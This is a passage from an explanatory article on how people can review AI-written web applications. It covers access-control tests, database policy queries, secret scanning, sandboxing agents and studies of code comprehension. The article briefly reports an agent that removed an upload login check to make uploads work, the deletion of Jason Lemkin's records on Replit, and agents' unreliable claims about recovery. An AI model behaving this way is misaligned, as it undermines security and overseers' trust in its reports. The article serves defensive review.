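The server should refuse the request, usually with the code 401, which means the visitor has not signed in. If the reply contains Ana's name, the login check is missing. The programmer repeats the test on addresses that change or delete something, on stored files and on the front-desk list. An application can have hundreds of addresses, so it makes sense to have a script send the requests.

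For the fourth step, the programmer creates two test patients and a test receptionist and repeats the requests as each of them. The rules determine the right results in advance:

| Request | Signed out | Ana | Ben | Receptionist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Ben's record | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Allow, without reasons |
| Cancel Ben's appointment | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| List appointments | Refuse | Ana's only | Ben's only | All, without reasons |

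The table includes requests that should succeed, because otherwise a site that refused every request would pass. The programmer has to read the server's full reply, since the page may hide data that the browser has already received. After Ana tries to cancel Ben's appointment, the programmer signs in as Ben to see whether the appointment still exists.

An agent can write the script for both steps, but a person should fill in the expected results, because an agent that works them out from its own code may record a missing restriction as correct behavior. The script can then run after every change. Five of the 13 developers Huang and colleagues observed tested their code more systematically when they used agents, and one had the agent write tests for every change.

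### Reading the rules, the history and the risky changes

If browser code can reach the database directly, the programmer also has to read the database's own rules. Supabase uses the database program PostgreSQL, which can list them:

```sql
select tablename, rowsecurity from pg_tables
  where schemaname = 'public';

select tablename, cmd, roles, qual, with_check from pg_policies
  where schemaname = 'public';
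```

The first query shows whether row-level security is on for each table. The second prints the conditions of every policy. The programmer compares each condition with the written rules, watching for `true` on private tables, and then checks the grants and any views, which the queries don't cover. Finally, they test access by querying each table with only the public key.

For secrets, the programmer searches the current files, the code that reaches the browser and the project's history. This command prints every past change that added or removed a Supabase secret key:

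```sh
git log --all -p -S 'sb_secret_'
```

Secret scanners can search for many other formats at once. The programmer also looks for guessable defaults such as `dev-secret`. If they find a real key, they issue a new one, switch the site to it and cancel the old one. An exposed key can stay usable for years if no one cancels it. According to IBM, Football Australia left keys to its Amazon cloud account in its website's code for more than 700 days.

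Most programmers can't read every line of a large application, but they can read the parts that control access and payments. In one application from the audit, the agent had fixed failing uploads by removing their login check. A reviewer reading that change would have asked why strangers should be able to upload files. They would also look for "TODO" comments, deleted checks and new ways to sign in. If the clinic takes deposits, they would check where the amount comes from. A patient can change a price that the browser sends, so the server has to look it up.

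Defra considers human review of AI-generated code essential and requires a second reviewer for security-critical parts. OWASP published an item on "Inappropriate Trust in AI Generated Code" alongside its 2025 Top 10. According to longform.social, it advises developers to read and fully understand such code. The list's lead author, Tanya Janca, said OWASP had no data showing that AI-generated code was causing significantly more risk than human-written code. OWASP added the item based on professional experience and community feedback.

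### Keeping the agent away from the real records

The programmer needs to send these requests to a copy of the site with invented patients, because testing whether strangers can delete appointments could delete real ones. The agent should work on this copy too. Defra advises requiring human approval before an AI model's output can write to a database, run a command or merge code. This approval step is a stronger safeguard than telling the agent to be careful, which did not protect Jason Lemkin's records on Replit.

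Backups should be in a separate account whose password is not on any computer the agent uses. They contain the same patient data, so they also need access rules and should be kept out of the project folder. The programmer should also restore one to check that it works, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's claims about whether lost records can be recovered.

### Can the person who prompted the code check it?

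The clinic manager can't read code, but even people who can program may not understand a program that an agent wrote for them. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues tested this in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) by having 54 computer science students each build a small web game similar to tic-tac-toe. A randomly chosen half had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that explained programming syntax but refused to write the game. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

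The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then did worse on questions about their own code, which they had to answer without looking at it, apart from short extracts in the questions:

| Question | With agent | With chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent versions is yours? | 59% | 96% |
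| What does this part do? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

The groups differed most on the second question, but that difference is not the most worrying, since people naturally remember what they typed. The third question is closer to what a reviewer has to do. The groups did equally well on the fourth, which suggests that students with the agent could still predict what the website would do. If that also holds for larger programs, the person who prompted the code may be able to test its behavior from two accounts but be less suited to reading the login code line by line.

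In a second task, the students had to add features without the agent, and neither group did clearly better. Those who had used the agent started with a more complete game but understood it less, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

How the students reviewed the agent's changes also seemed to matter. Six of them had at least sometimes sent the next prompt without reviewing the last change, which accepted it automatically. They answered 62% of the questions correctly on average. The seven who had accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78%, still below the chatbot group's average of about 84%. Those seven had also done better on a quiz before the experiment. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the quiz scores, but the groups were tiny and some students may have been in both.

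Nobody had told the students that they would be asked questions afterward, and some saw no reason to read the code because they could see the game working. One student rarely reviewed the changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". A professional who is responsible for the code may read more of it.

In the Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) studied what programmers learn when they use AI to work with an unfamiliar software library. They gave 52 developers two short tasks and let a random half use an AI assistant. On a 27-point quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower. Anthropic gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, possibly because the developers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

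Within the AI group, four people who had the assistant write everything scored 39%. Two people who also had it write the code, but then asked questions until they understood it, scored 86% and took less than five minutes longer. A sample of two is too small to show that asking questions caused the higher score, because those two may have been more curious or more capable.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Long experience therefore doesn't seem to remove the problem when the library is new. A critic quoted by InfoQ (2026) points out that the experiment measured learning, not programming in general. That limitation matters less for someone vibe coding in an unfamiliar field, since nearly everything in the program is new to them.

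Experienced developers can also produce working code that they can't explain. In a March 2026 study, *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen had ten experienced developers add features to an unfamiliar web application with GitHub Copilot. One developer's code passed 112 of 136 tests, compared with a median of 66, but the developer scored zero when asked to explain the work and admitted to not really looking at any files. This developer often asked Copilot to check its own work.

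In a study of ten developers, four both passed many tests and explained their solutions well. These four spent only 1.5% of their time browsing code files and about a quarter of it watching what the agent did, and they often tried out the application themselves. The study is too small to establish what produces understanding, but it suggests that a person can follow an agent's work closely without reading the whole program.

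### Do agents make people careless reviewers?

Someone who sees an agent succeed many times may begin to check its work less. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) looked for this effect in 669 developers across 103 projects, before and after their projects adopted agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive.

This change may not reflect growing carelessness, because reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in projects where agents were not active. Awan therefore attributes it to wider trends in software development. The projects with agents differed in that pull request descriptions became 77% longer and testing improved slightly. Longer descriptions may not mean more human effort, because agents can write them too.

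The comparison makes it unlikely that agents within a project were the main cause of less detailed reviews. It is weaker evidence about AI as a whole, since developers in the other projects may have used chatbots or autocomplete privately. Whatever the cause, less detailed reviews are a problem if the amount of code is growing. Companies may be different, because Chen and Stratton found that reviews there took longer after developers began using agents.

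### How much review a project needs

Reviews take time, and the teacher's practice timer does not need nine steps. How much review makes sense depends mainly on what a mistake could do and to whom:

| Project | Reasonable review |
|---|---|
| A practice timer on the teacher's own laptop | Try it out |
| A public game or page of opening hours, without accounts | Try it out, search for secrets, and check that nothing private is online |
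| A booking site with parents' phone numbers | All nine steps, by someone who can read the code |
| Patient records or payments | All nine steps, and an outside security expert |

Light review is reasonable for a program that is private, disposable and free of personal data, but only if all three are true. A tool that only its maker uses can still do damage if it can delete their email, and a disposable prototype can still leak a real customer list. Projects also change, so if the teacher puts the timer online and adds accounts for pupils, the timer needs a new review. Even for a private tool, the agent should not have access to files that its user can't risk losing.

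An outside expert is worth paying for when a leak could seriously harm people who never agreed to the risk, or when nobody involved can read the code. The expert should be someone who did not prompt the AI and has experience attacking websites. The manager can lower the cost by preparing the list of data, the written rules and the test accounts. If the piano teacher can't find or afford a reviewer, an established booking service is probably the better choice.

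Practitioners disagree about how long people will need to read code. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in March 2026 that AI-generated code posed "intolerable risks" for many organizations. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* reports that NCSC head Richard Horne said software produced without human review could spread vulnerabilities, but that well-trained AI tools could greatly improve security if they wrote secure-by-design software. Forrester's *Agentic Software Development Takes The Lead* predicts that as AI improves and trust grows, developers will eventually review little code, "if at all". Willison already leaves some production code unread, but one developer in Huang and colleagues' survey described "always reading the output and steering".

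The NCSC and Forrester disagree partly because the NCSC was describing the present and Forrester the future. They also disagree about what could replace reading the code. Growing trust is a poor reason to stop reading it, because a missing restriction rarely causes the visible failures that would reduce trust. Automatic tests and firm limits on what a program can do are better reasons. The Record reports that the NCSC wants more automated review and testing, and Computer Weekly reports that it is also considering how to limit the damage that unsafe code can do. If the clinic's site had to pass the tests from both patients' accounts before every release, the programmer could reasonably read less of the calendar code, though the manager would still have to decide who may see the reason for a visit.
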